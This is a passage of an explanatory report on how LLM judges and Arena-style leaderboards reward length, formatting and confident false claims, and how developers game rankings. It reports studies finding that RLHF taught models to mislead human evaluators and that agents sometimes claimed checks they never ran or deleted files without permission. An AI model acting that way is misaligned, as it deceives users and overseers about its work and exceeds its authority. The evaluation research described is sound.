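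The score for the padded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the judge always picked the longer answer.

| Judge | Score on padded pairs |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

On the truncated pairs, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they can all detect when extra length improves an answer. But Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also prefer longer answers when the added text contributes nothing useful.

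With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on each score could be as large as 0.28. The two highest scores are clearly above zero, while Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for short answers could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the expansions, so the two Gemini judges may have been responding partly to a familiar style. That can't explain Llama 3.3 70B's score, since that model comes from a different company.

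Soumik also tried several ways of prompting the judges, such as asking them to reason step by step or showing them each pair of answers in both orders. None of these reduced the preference for length in every judge.

### A study that found almost no length bias

By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found in *Reliability without Validity* that judges barely favoured longer answers. They ran 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. No judge had a correlation above 0.011, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001.

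The two studies measure different things, because the MT-Bench answers come from different models and vary in quality as well as length. But the variation in quality makes such tiny correlations harder to explain. If the better answers are even slightly longer on average, a perfectly fair judge's judgments should correlate somewhat with length.

One possible cause is the way the researchers combined results from the two orders in which each judge saw a pair. If their program swapped the answers but did not reverse the sign of the length difference, the two halves would largely cancel out. This is only a guess, but other researchers could check it once the data are public. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length bias is gone, because they used only one set of instructions for the judges. Until someone explains the conflict, Soumik's test is a better guide to how judges treat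 padding, because it controls what the extra words contain.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting may now affect some judges more than length does. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown. The preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only GPT-4o was close to neutral, at +0.10. Claude Sonnet 4's judgements therefore seem to be affected little by padding but strongly by formatting.

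Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for them is fair. To find out how much, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four model judges that favoured it chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the bias but didn't remove it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from +0.76 to +0.60.

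Bharadwaj and colleagues found a smaller gap between models and people. Models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked structure too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. Their human sample was much larger than Soumik's, so their result deserves more weight, although they tested lists rather than Markdown in general. The result suggests that people find lists helpful for many of the short questions in such tests.

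The preference also appears in training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons and found that when only one of the two answers was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to favour lists, even for questions that need a connected explanation. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that preference models commonly favour lists, emojis and similar features, and that training can easily amplify this.

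Arena's voters seem to be less influenced by formatting than Soumik's judges. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, length affected votes far more than lists, headers or bold text did. The two results aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS measured ordinary variation between answers, while Soumik switched the formatting on or off. Still, a developer that adds bold headings to every answer might gain more from a judge model than from human voters.

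Some preferences are for features of style that are harder to count than headings or emojis. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of the writing of ten language models, and compared this with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative. An answer can therefore gain or lose a little because it sounds like a particular model.

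### How much of the reward for length do people share?

Hu and colleagues' human test allows a rough estimate for AlpacaEval's judge. They compared detailed answers with the ordinary baseline and with baseline answers of similar length. The difference between the two win rates is roughly what an answer gains from being longer than its rival:

| Detailed answers from | Gain with human raters | Gain with the judge |
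|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.1 points | 7.8 points |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

On average, people rewarded the extra length with about 5 points and the judge with about 7, so the human reward was roughly two-thirds of the judge's. This is a loose estimate because it rests on three models and 25 raters, and the judge gave Qwen a smaller reward than people did. The longer answers probably deserved at most two-thirds of the judge's reward, because people can also mistake length for thoroughness.

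The share is likely to be lower for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reward padding even when it adds no facts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 show no clear sign of rewarding length for its own sake, though Claude's preference for Markdown could affect a ranking in a similar way. Newer reward models may instead underrate long answers. A developer can't assume that a newer judge behaves like any of these, but testing it on 75 pairs like Soumik's would take little work.

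## Do judges and users notice false statements?

A false statement lowers a model's rank only if the voter or judge notices it. Arena's figures from 2026 suggest that its voters' preferences are only weakly related to factual accuracy. Judge models tend to miss errors they would have made themselves.

### How an invented detail wins votes

Suppose someone asks when a small museum in their town opened. One model replies that it opened in May 1923, in a former grain store, with money from a local doctor. Another says it doesn't know and suggests asking the museum. If the first model made everything up, the voter would only find out by checking each detail, which takes several minutes and brings no reward. To a voter who doesn't check, the first answer looks well informed and the second looks unhelpful.

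Models are especially likely to get details like these wrong. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model of limited size can't store every arbitrary fact, so it makes mistakes on specific dates, numerical constants and the attributes of little-known things. Such details also make an answer look well researched.

In an example Surge AI gives from Arena's data, a user asked for the top five companies to work for. The winning answer said that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple ranked first to fifth, in that order, on lists by Fortune, Glassdoor and LinkedIn, and it added salary figures. According to Surge, none of this was true. The losing answer named companies that do top those lists and warned that the rankings change from year to year. The three identical rankings might have made a careful reader suspicious, but someone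 in a hurry would have seen a lot of useful information.

### More claims, more errors

Longer answers usually make more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. If each claim has probability p of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − p^n

If each claim is 95% likely to be true, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of at least one error, and one with 30 claims has a 79% chance. The longer answer also contains 19 more true claims on average, so it may still be better. But a voter who doesn't check the claims sees 20 more pieces of information and doesn't notice any errors among them.

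Real answers on Arena seem to be less accurate than those in this example. *Factuality in the Arena*, Arena's July 2026 report on an audit of its conversations, found that 87% of the checkable claims in ordinary text chats were true, with an average of five claims per answer. In search chats, where models can look things up, 89% were true, with almost ten claims per answer. By the same formula, a typical text answer would have about a 50% chance of containing a false claim, and a typical search answer about 69%. The real shares are probably lower, because one mistaken belief can produce several false claims in the same answer. Even so, voters must often see false claims.

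Simply telling models to write less can make their answers less accurate. When Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, did this in its Phare benchmark (2025), most models became less factually reliable, and in the worst cases their resistance to hallucination fell by 20%. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a mistake takes space. If someone asks for a brief explanation of why Japan won the Second World War, a good answer first has to say that it didn't. A model told to be brief may accept the false premise instead.

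An answer's length matters less than what the model includes in it. Each added sentence of trivia is another chance to be wrong, but a sentence such as "I'm not sure about the date" makes the reader less likely to be misled.

### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

The most quoted figure about Arena's voters comes from a critic, Surge AI, which reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the losing answer correctly said that they differ. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64.

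Taken literally, a 52% disagreement rate is surprisingly high, since choosing between two answers by coin toss would produce a rate of about 50%. With 500 votes, the margin of error is more than four points, so the voters would be no better than chance at predicting the reviewers' choices. Some disagreement is normal. Even AlpacaEval's paid raters matched the majority only about two-thirds of the time, but that is still much better than chance.

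Surge doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. If it picked close or suspicious cases, the figure shows little about ordinary votes. Surge also doesn't separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about taste. It makes its money from careful voting, which gives it a reason to look for bad votes.

Arena's founders got a very different result when they ran their own check. Their 2024 paper found good agreement between community votes and expert ratings, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. The experts were graduate students who checked facts with a search engine, and they agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time. But some comparisons were between models of very different quality, which makes agreement easier. Both studies come from organisations with an interest in the result,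 and neither establishes how often today's voters miss a false statement.

### Why confidence works on people

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared people's overall preferences with the specific faults in each answer. The preferences reflected most kinds of fault reasonably well, but gave too little weight to factual errors. The paper also tested answers that models had written to be more or less assertive. People noticed fewer of the factual errors in the assertive ones, which helps explain how a careful person can miss an error.

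Hosking and colleagues found that tone affected people even when they were marking errors directly. The problem is therefore worse than voters caring too little about facts, which a developer could address by asking people to look only for errors. Hosking and colleagues also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. Preference tuning made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by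 18 on the programming problems.

These models learned to mislead people without being trained to do so, because the training rewarded answers that looked right, and those were easier to learn to produce than correct answers. The participants also had far more time than most people spend on an Arena vote. However, the models were small and are now well out of date, and both tasks were hard for them. Training a stronger model this way is less likely to favour convincing false answers to questions it can answer correctly.

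A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off in political conversations. It tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This suggests that the problem didn't disappear with larger models, although persuading someone about a policy is a different task from winning a vote for the better answer, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

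### What Arena found when it checked the facts

Arena's more recent audit used a random sample of the site's own conversations, with about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. Arena extracted more than 2 million separate claims and kept only those that someone could check on the web. "The current US president is 82 years old" would count, but "the current president is doing a good job" wouldn't. AI agents with web search then estimated the probability that each claim was true.

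Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave more weight to factuality. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models mostly gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

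The changes over time weaken the case for competing even more. Preference scores had risen at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had steadily become more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, from 2025. LMArena had argued that a model's score can rise by a sizeable amount only if the model has improved substantially. These models may well have improved in other ways, such as writing more clearly or producing better code, but their higher scores were poor evidence that they had become more accurate.

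The weak correlation doesn't prove that voters fail to notice errors. Arena compared the models' overall scores, which doesn't reveal why somebody preferred a particular answer. A refusal contains no false claims but usually loses, and a long, mostly correct answer may deserve to win despite a mistake. Arena also used AI systems to check the claims, though it adjusted their estimates using claims it had already verified. Still, the two scores should have been much more strongly correlated if voters reliably penalised false claims.

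Accuracy also varied by subject. It was highest in mathematics, reasonably good in software, medicine and science, and lowest on legal and government questions, where a confident mistake about a deadline or a benefit could cost someone a lot of money.

### What judge models miss

A judge model always processes both answers in full, and it contains more factual information than almost any voter knows. But AlpacaEval's judge receives only the instruction and the two answers, so it can't look anything up. If the judge's training didn't cover when a museum opened, an invented date looks as plausible as the real one.

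Using SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style), a large collection of existing tests, Feuer and colleagues found that judges' preferences don't track knowledge or safety. They also found that SOS-Bench scores depended mostly on an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from example answers, and less on preference tuning. A developer that watches only the judge's win rate could therefore focus on preference tuning, even though it does less for knowledge and safety.

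*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly, using pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, chose the correct answer only slightly more often than chance. This result is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026, which can solve far harder problems. It is more relevant to older papers on preference tuning, many of which used GPT-4o or similar models as judges.

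A stronger judge can still miss errors. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that judges were much better at marking answers to questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with helped a lot. A small model given reference answers checked by people agreed with human graders more often than GPT-4o given references written by a model. But AlpacaEval has no verified reference answers, and open-ended questions often don't have a single correct one.

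Judge models miss false statements most often when the answers resemble their own. If a model has wrongly learned that a treaty dates from 1875, it may give that date in its own answers and accept it in other models' answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that judge models preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers. Part of the gap may arise because judges favour the style they write in, and part because some questions are too hard for them, which would also lead them to accept other models' mistakes.

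Even a better judge misses some errors, which limits what a developer can gain by tuning against it. The tuned model makes fewer of the errors that the judge detects and penalises. Errors the judge misses carry no penalty, and training can even encourage them if they make the answer look more complete.

A judge could search the web before deciding, but that would remove much of its price advantage. AlpacaEval 2 costs about one cent per comparison, whereas Arena's text comparisons contained about ten claims each, and Arena's system uses several checkers for every claim.

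### Exams also punish "I don't know"

Preference benchmarks encourage guessing, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary exams do too. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model scores highest by always guessing. Mohsin and colleagues make the same criticism of MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, three widely used tests of knowledge and reasoning.

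Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold, t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. The average score for a guess becomes:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

A guess earns a positive score on average only if its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average, so the model scores higher by answering "I don't know".

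An exam at least never gives points for a wrong answer, whereas a vote can. Suppose voters prefer a confident answer to "I don't know" unless they notice that the confident one is false, and they notice 30% of the time. A model whose guesses are right 20% of the time will win:

0.2 + 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.76

A model that guesses wins 76% of its comparisons with an honest model, although 80% of its answers are wrong. On an ordinary exam, the same guesses would earn 20% of the points.

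Voting has one advantage over ordinary exams, which never give credit for "I don't know": a voter who values honesty can choose that answer over a dubious one. But exams are easier to fix, because the examiner already has the answer key and only has to change the scoring, while the people running a preference benchmark first have to find out which answers are false.

Some theoretical work suggests that hallucination can't be eliminated. Mohsin and colleagues prove that for any list of models that a computer program could generate, there is some set of correct answers on which every model on the list makes mistakes. Their proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, so it doesn't rule out a model that responds "I don't know" when it would otherwise make something up. Such a model would answer fewer questions, and whether that puts it at a disadvantage depends on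 how people score it.

### Scoring the facts themselves

Accuracy can be measured separately from preference. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines four kinds of test: questions about images, factual questions answered from memory, questions the model can research with a search tool, and a test called FACTS Grounding. It is harder to raise a model's scores on these tests by making its answers more appealing. But a developer still has to decide how much a gain in accuracy is worth if users like the new version less.

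Arena combines accuracy and preference in one ranking. For each comparison, it averages the estimated truth of the claims in each answer. The result for answers A and B is:

factuality result = logistic((truth_A − truth_B) / τ)

Here τ is a fixed number that makes these results vary about as much as ordinary votes do. Arena then chooses the ratings that best fit both the votes and the factuality results, weighting the votes 75% and the factuality results 25%. Arena expects this to be enough to keep unfactual models from the top of the ranking. When the factuality ranking launched in July 2026, however, visitors had to switch it on, so the default ranking still did not account for factuality.

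An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. This reverses the usual incentive, as a comparison of the four scoring methods shows:

| Scoring method | "I don't know" against a true answer | "I don't know" against a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam | Loses | Ties |
| Exam with the penalty of Kalai and colleagues | Loses | Wins |
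| Human vote | Usually loses | Often loses if the voter misses the error |
| Arena's factuality result | Ties | Wins |

If answers were scored only on factual accuracy, the safest strategy would be to say nothing. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges this and calls such an answer "completely useless". The votes are meant to penalise answers like this.

Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are true can reward padding. Suppose an answer makes four true claims and one false one, so 80% of its claims are true. If the model adds 15 easy facts that nobody needed, the share rises to 95%, but the false claim is still there and is harder for a reader to spot. A developer that tuned for this measure could end up padding answers with safe facts, which voters may also like. Also counting the false claims would show that their number hadn't fallen.

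### Antidote: experts who know how things turned out

Surge AI says the human judges for its leaderboard, Antidote, are experts who grade answers in their own fields. They use questions from their own past, often ones they asked weeks earlier, so they may already know what worked. For example, an engineer can compare two suggestions for fixing a fault with the fix that solved it. This addresses a problem with Arena, whose visitors vote before they have acted on the advice.

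The raters also run code and check citations. In one example, a user asked how to repair their dopamine receptors. One model's answer was a densely formatted essay with a link to a medical study after almost every claim. The studies were real, but the raters found that they were unrelated to the claims. A voter who saw that the links worked might have trusted the answer more. The other model's answer separated what researchers know from what is still theory, and identified which evidence came from rodents.

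Another rater, who lived near Latham, New York, asked for small towns nearby that were good for kayaking. One answer listed five towns with five restaurants each. The rater found that most of the restaurants didn't exist. A judge model or a voter in another country could not easily have known that without looking them up.

Antidote is still a preference ranking. Its raters are supposed to reward good taste and candour as well as accuracy, so a high score doesn't show how many false statements a model makes. Its first edition covers everyday use, and Surge plans others for medicine, law and engineering. The method is probably best suited to those fields, where a specialist can catch errors the public would miss. But the raters' questions may differ from those of people who know little about a subject and most need reliable answers.

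### Arena's Alignment Index: did the agent do what it claimed?

Some false statements are about the model's own work. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may report that it ran all the tests when it ran none. Arena's factuality score can't detect this, because the web has no record of what happened in a private session. The user may miss it too, because the false report looks like a true one.

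Arena launched its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026. The index covers this kind of error, which Arena calls "deceptive completion", as well as unauthorised actions and false attribution. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena reported that newer generations did better, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

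These errors are easier to prove than errors in a doubtful historical claim. If an agent says it tested a program, the record of its session should show the test. But the index measures conduct broadly, so a model could score badly for deleting files even if it reported everything truthfully.

The Alignment Index and Arena's main text ranking are hard to compare directly. Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models on the index. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the index's first edition, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. In the text ranking for the week to November 22, two of Google's Gemini 4 models held the first two places. Arena's log of changes up to October 26 doesn't show GPT-6.1 Sol joining the text ranking, so its place on the two lists can't be compared for that period.

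Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) is a closer comparison because it also uses agent sessions. It combines task completion, users' praise and complaints, how well a model follows corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 was first, Claude Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol 13th, while Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15. Newer models had joined since the Alignment Index came out, which explains part of the difference. But Opus 5.5 was far ahead of Sol at coding and, by IT之家's account, some way from the top on alignment, so skill at a task and honesty about it don't seem closely related.

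Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was one of the models that fell most when Arena took account of factuality in July. Its successor, version 1.2, later had 1500 points for preference on Arena's chart of the best models at each price. That was six fewer than Claude Fable 5, a gap so small that voters would choose between the two almost evenly. Meta may have made version 1.2 more accurate, as it had done with 1.1, but we can't tell from the preference score.

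### Errors people accept and errors they never see

A voter who picks an answer with a false claim may have made a reasonable choice. Arena's guide to the factuality ranking compares an answer that has a lot of information, 90% of it true, with one that has very little information, all of it true. It suggests that people would prefer the second only when the stakes are extremely high. Someone planning a day trip may well prefer ten suggestions, one of them a café that has closed, to two that are certain to be right.

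The cake-pan voter, by contrast, presumably wanted the correct size and chose the wrong answer because they believed it. They may discover the error when they bake the cake, but by then their vote has counted in favour of the model that gave it. In another of Surge's examples, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz*, and the voter may never learn of the mistake.

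A vote for an answer with errors looks the same whether the voter accepted the errors or missed them. If voters knowingly accept errors, a leaderboard that penalises errors heavily goes against their preferences. If they don't notice the errors, penalising them brings the ranking closer to what they wanted. Arena's 25% weight for facts may therefore be too high for questions about day trips and far too low for questions about medicine or tax.

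Arena could find out which explanation is more common by showing the results from its existing claim-checking system to a random half of voters before they choose. If those voters picked the same answers as the other half, most of the errors in winning answers would be ones that people accept. If they chose the more accurate answer much more often, ordinary votes would be rewarding models for mistakes that users hadn't knowingly accepted.

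## What tuning for a leaderboard does to a model and its developer

Arena argues that a model can't rise far in its ranking unless it becomes substantially better. A developer could test this by tuning one copy of a model for votes, leaving another copy alone, and comparing the two on Arena and on other tests. The closest published evidence comes from Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and a small training experiment by some of Arena's critics. Both suggest that a developer can raise a preference score a great deal without a matching improvement elsewhere, but neither shows clearly that the tuned model got worse. In the same month as Meta's release, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter users and caused them problems. OpenAI traced this partly to feedback from its own product, and its account doesn't link the problem to Arena.

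### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, which put the model second on the leaderboard. It attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, without the experimental version's tuning.

Arena responded within days. In the statement that Willison reproduced, it said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the disputed head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the site and said it was changing its rules to prevent a repeat. On April 12 the downloadable version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

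Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". Gabriel described the one on Arena as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena", according to the news report *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. The announcement had included the word "experimental" from the start, so Meta hadn't completely hidden the difference, but a customer could easily have assumed that the score was for the model Meta was offering.

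Tuning a model for the leaderboard and releasing a different one are separate problems. If Meta had also released the experimental version, people could at least have used the model that voters liked. Instead, the score was based on answers unlike those the downloadable model gave.

The fall of 30 places was less serious than it sounds. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The research group Epoch AI compiles an index from many benchmarks, and its *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out. The two lists cover different models, so their ranks are only roughly comparable, but both suggest that Maverick was a respectable model well short of second best.

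Maverick is good evidence that tuning can change a model's rank, because both versions came from the same developer at the same time. It is much weaker evidence about what else the tuning changed, because Epoch AI's index covers the released version and can't show whether the experimental one had become less accurate or merely friendlier and more talkative.

### Why the best of 27 variants looks too good

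Meta had also been testing many other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several sources covering about 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that in the three months leading up to Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site, Google had ten, and the start-up Reka had one. Adding Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. A developer could see all its results privately and publish only the best.

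Publishing only the highest score among several variants inflates a model's rating even if the variants are equally good. Suppose each of 27 variants has a true rating of 1400. Their measured scores will still differ because they get different questions and voters. If these random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, about two-thirds of the variants will score between 1390 and 1410, but the highest score will be about 1420 on average. A developer that publishes only that score makes its model look about 20 points stronger than it is.

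The size of the effect depends on the number of variants and on how noisy the scores are:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so variants. More votes per variant also shrink it, since against evenly matched opponents the standard deviation is roughly:

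347 / √(number of votes)

An error of 10 points therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes for each variant. With four times as many votes, the error would be 5 points, and the best of 27 variants would look only 10 points too strong.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. Several of them work for Cohere, which develops its own models. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's small image model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

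LMArena replied to the paper that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points each way. That is correct, and a 17-point gap is roughly what one would expect by chance. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from chance differences. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to explain by chance alone.

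The same problem affects benchmarks with right answers. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 of them and estimated that luck had inflated the top score by more than one percentage point on seven. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than the amount luck has probably added to today's best scores. So even if a developer ignores Arena and advertises its best result on a programming test, luck may have inflated that result too.

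### How new votes remove luck but not taste

LMArena's main reply is that the bias soon disappears, because a released model keeps collecting votes. In the example, the winning variant has a measured score of 1420 after 1,200 votes. New votes will be consistent with its true rating of 1400, so the remaining excess is approximately:

20 × 1,200 / (1,200 + new votes)

The bias is 7.5 points after 2,000 new votes and 2 points after 10,800. If Arena counted only the new votes, there would be no bias.

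LMArena estimates that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points once the winner has 3,000 votes. The simple formula above gives a similar figure, 14. Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation.

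LMArena is right about the larger figures. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Sampling error alone would be that large only if each variant had about 30 votes, so a gain of this size would require real differences in how much voters like the variants.

Such differences are plausible, though, and new votes won't remove them. Suppose the 27 variants also differ in their true appeal to voters, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured score will now be about 28 points above the average. Roughly half of this lead is luck and will fade as new votes come in. The other 14 points will remain because voters like that variant more.

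LMArena thinks this is how the system should work, since testing helps a developer find its best model. That is true if voters chose the variant because it was clearer or more accurate, but if they chose it for its emojis, the developer has only found the version voters like best, and thousands of new votes will just confirm that preference.

Small details may also decide comparisons between variants. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as their ratings predicted. If the ratings implied that a new version would beat the old one 53% of the time, it would actually win about 54%. The researchers attribute this to people judging nearly identical answers on the few things that differ. The effect was related to how similar the answers were in wording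 and formatting. It hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but it affects the comparison a developer makes when choosing between two versions.

### Who gets Arena's data

Private testing also gives a developer data, because a company that runs its own model can record every request Arena's visitors send to the model. Singh and colleagues say that when an outside company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for the data and can get only 20% of it. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

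Arena also showed some developers' models more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons in a day, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much data as the leading academic and non-profit labs.

LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of the best models. This is reasonable for a website, but it gives the most data to the developers that are already ahead.

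In one of its corrections, LMArena says the paper put open models' share at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%, because the calculation left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The May 2025 version of the paper lists fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from open-weight models, with 29.7%. Anyone can download open-weight models, but their training data may be secret. The two shares add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is about what counts as open.

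Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from the comparisons, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking if people's questions change afterwards. In a simulation with four models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task, but only 20% of the time on another. Removing D before the second kind became common changed the final order of the models, because B's early wins still counted and it avoided most of the comparisons it would have lost. Arena's real questions have changed too. Requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, which would help readers but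 wouldn't correct the ratings.

### Training on Arena's requests

To test how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, giving each the same amount of training on example answers. Arena data made up none of the first version's examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks.

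GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 26.4 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The paper's widely quoted gain of 112% is relative to the starting win rate.

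LMArena objects that the experiment doesn't show what would happen on Arena, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of questions and a judge model instead of voters. Singh and colleagues used Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure is for models in general and may not hold for models trained on data that closely resemble the test. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a great deal with requests like Arena's when GPT-4o is the judge, but how much it would help with human voters is uncertain.

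The researchers conclude that the gains are highly specific and don't carry over to other tasks, but one multiple-choice test, MMLU, isn't enough to show that. Practice at answering chat requests is unlikely to teach a model much history or chemistry. It would be more useful to test whether the model also gives better answers to people who have never used Arena, which MMLU doesn't measure.

There isn't much sign of harm either. The MMLU score was lowest with 30% Arena data and recovered most of the loss with 70%, so it didn't fall steadily as the share rose. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so some of these small differences may be chance. A developer of a general chatbot might accept a loss of 0.6 points on MMLU for such a large gain with users, but it would be a bad trade for a company that gained only a higher rank.

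Memorising questions probably wouldn't explain much of a similar gain on the live site, because only 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including very similar ones. A model would have to gain mostly by learning what Arena's visitors tend to ask and which answers they like.

### What Arena and its critics still dispute

The dispute over fairness is the hardest of these to settle from outside. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as it tested for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues reply that Cohere had never tested private variants before their own experiments, and that no academic lab tested any in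 the period they studied. They think only some companies knew that private testing was available.

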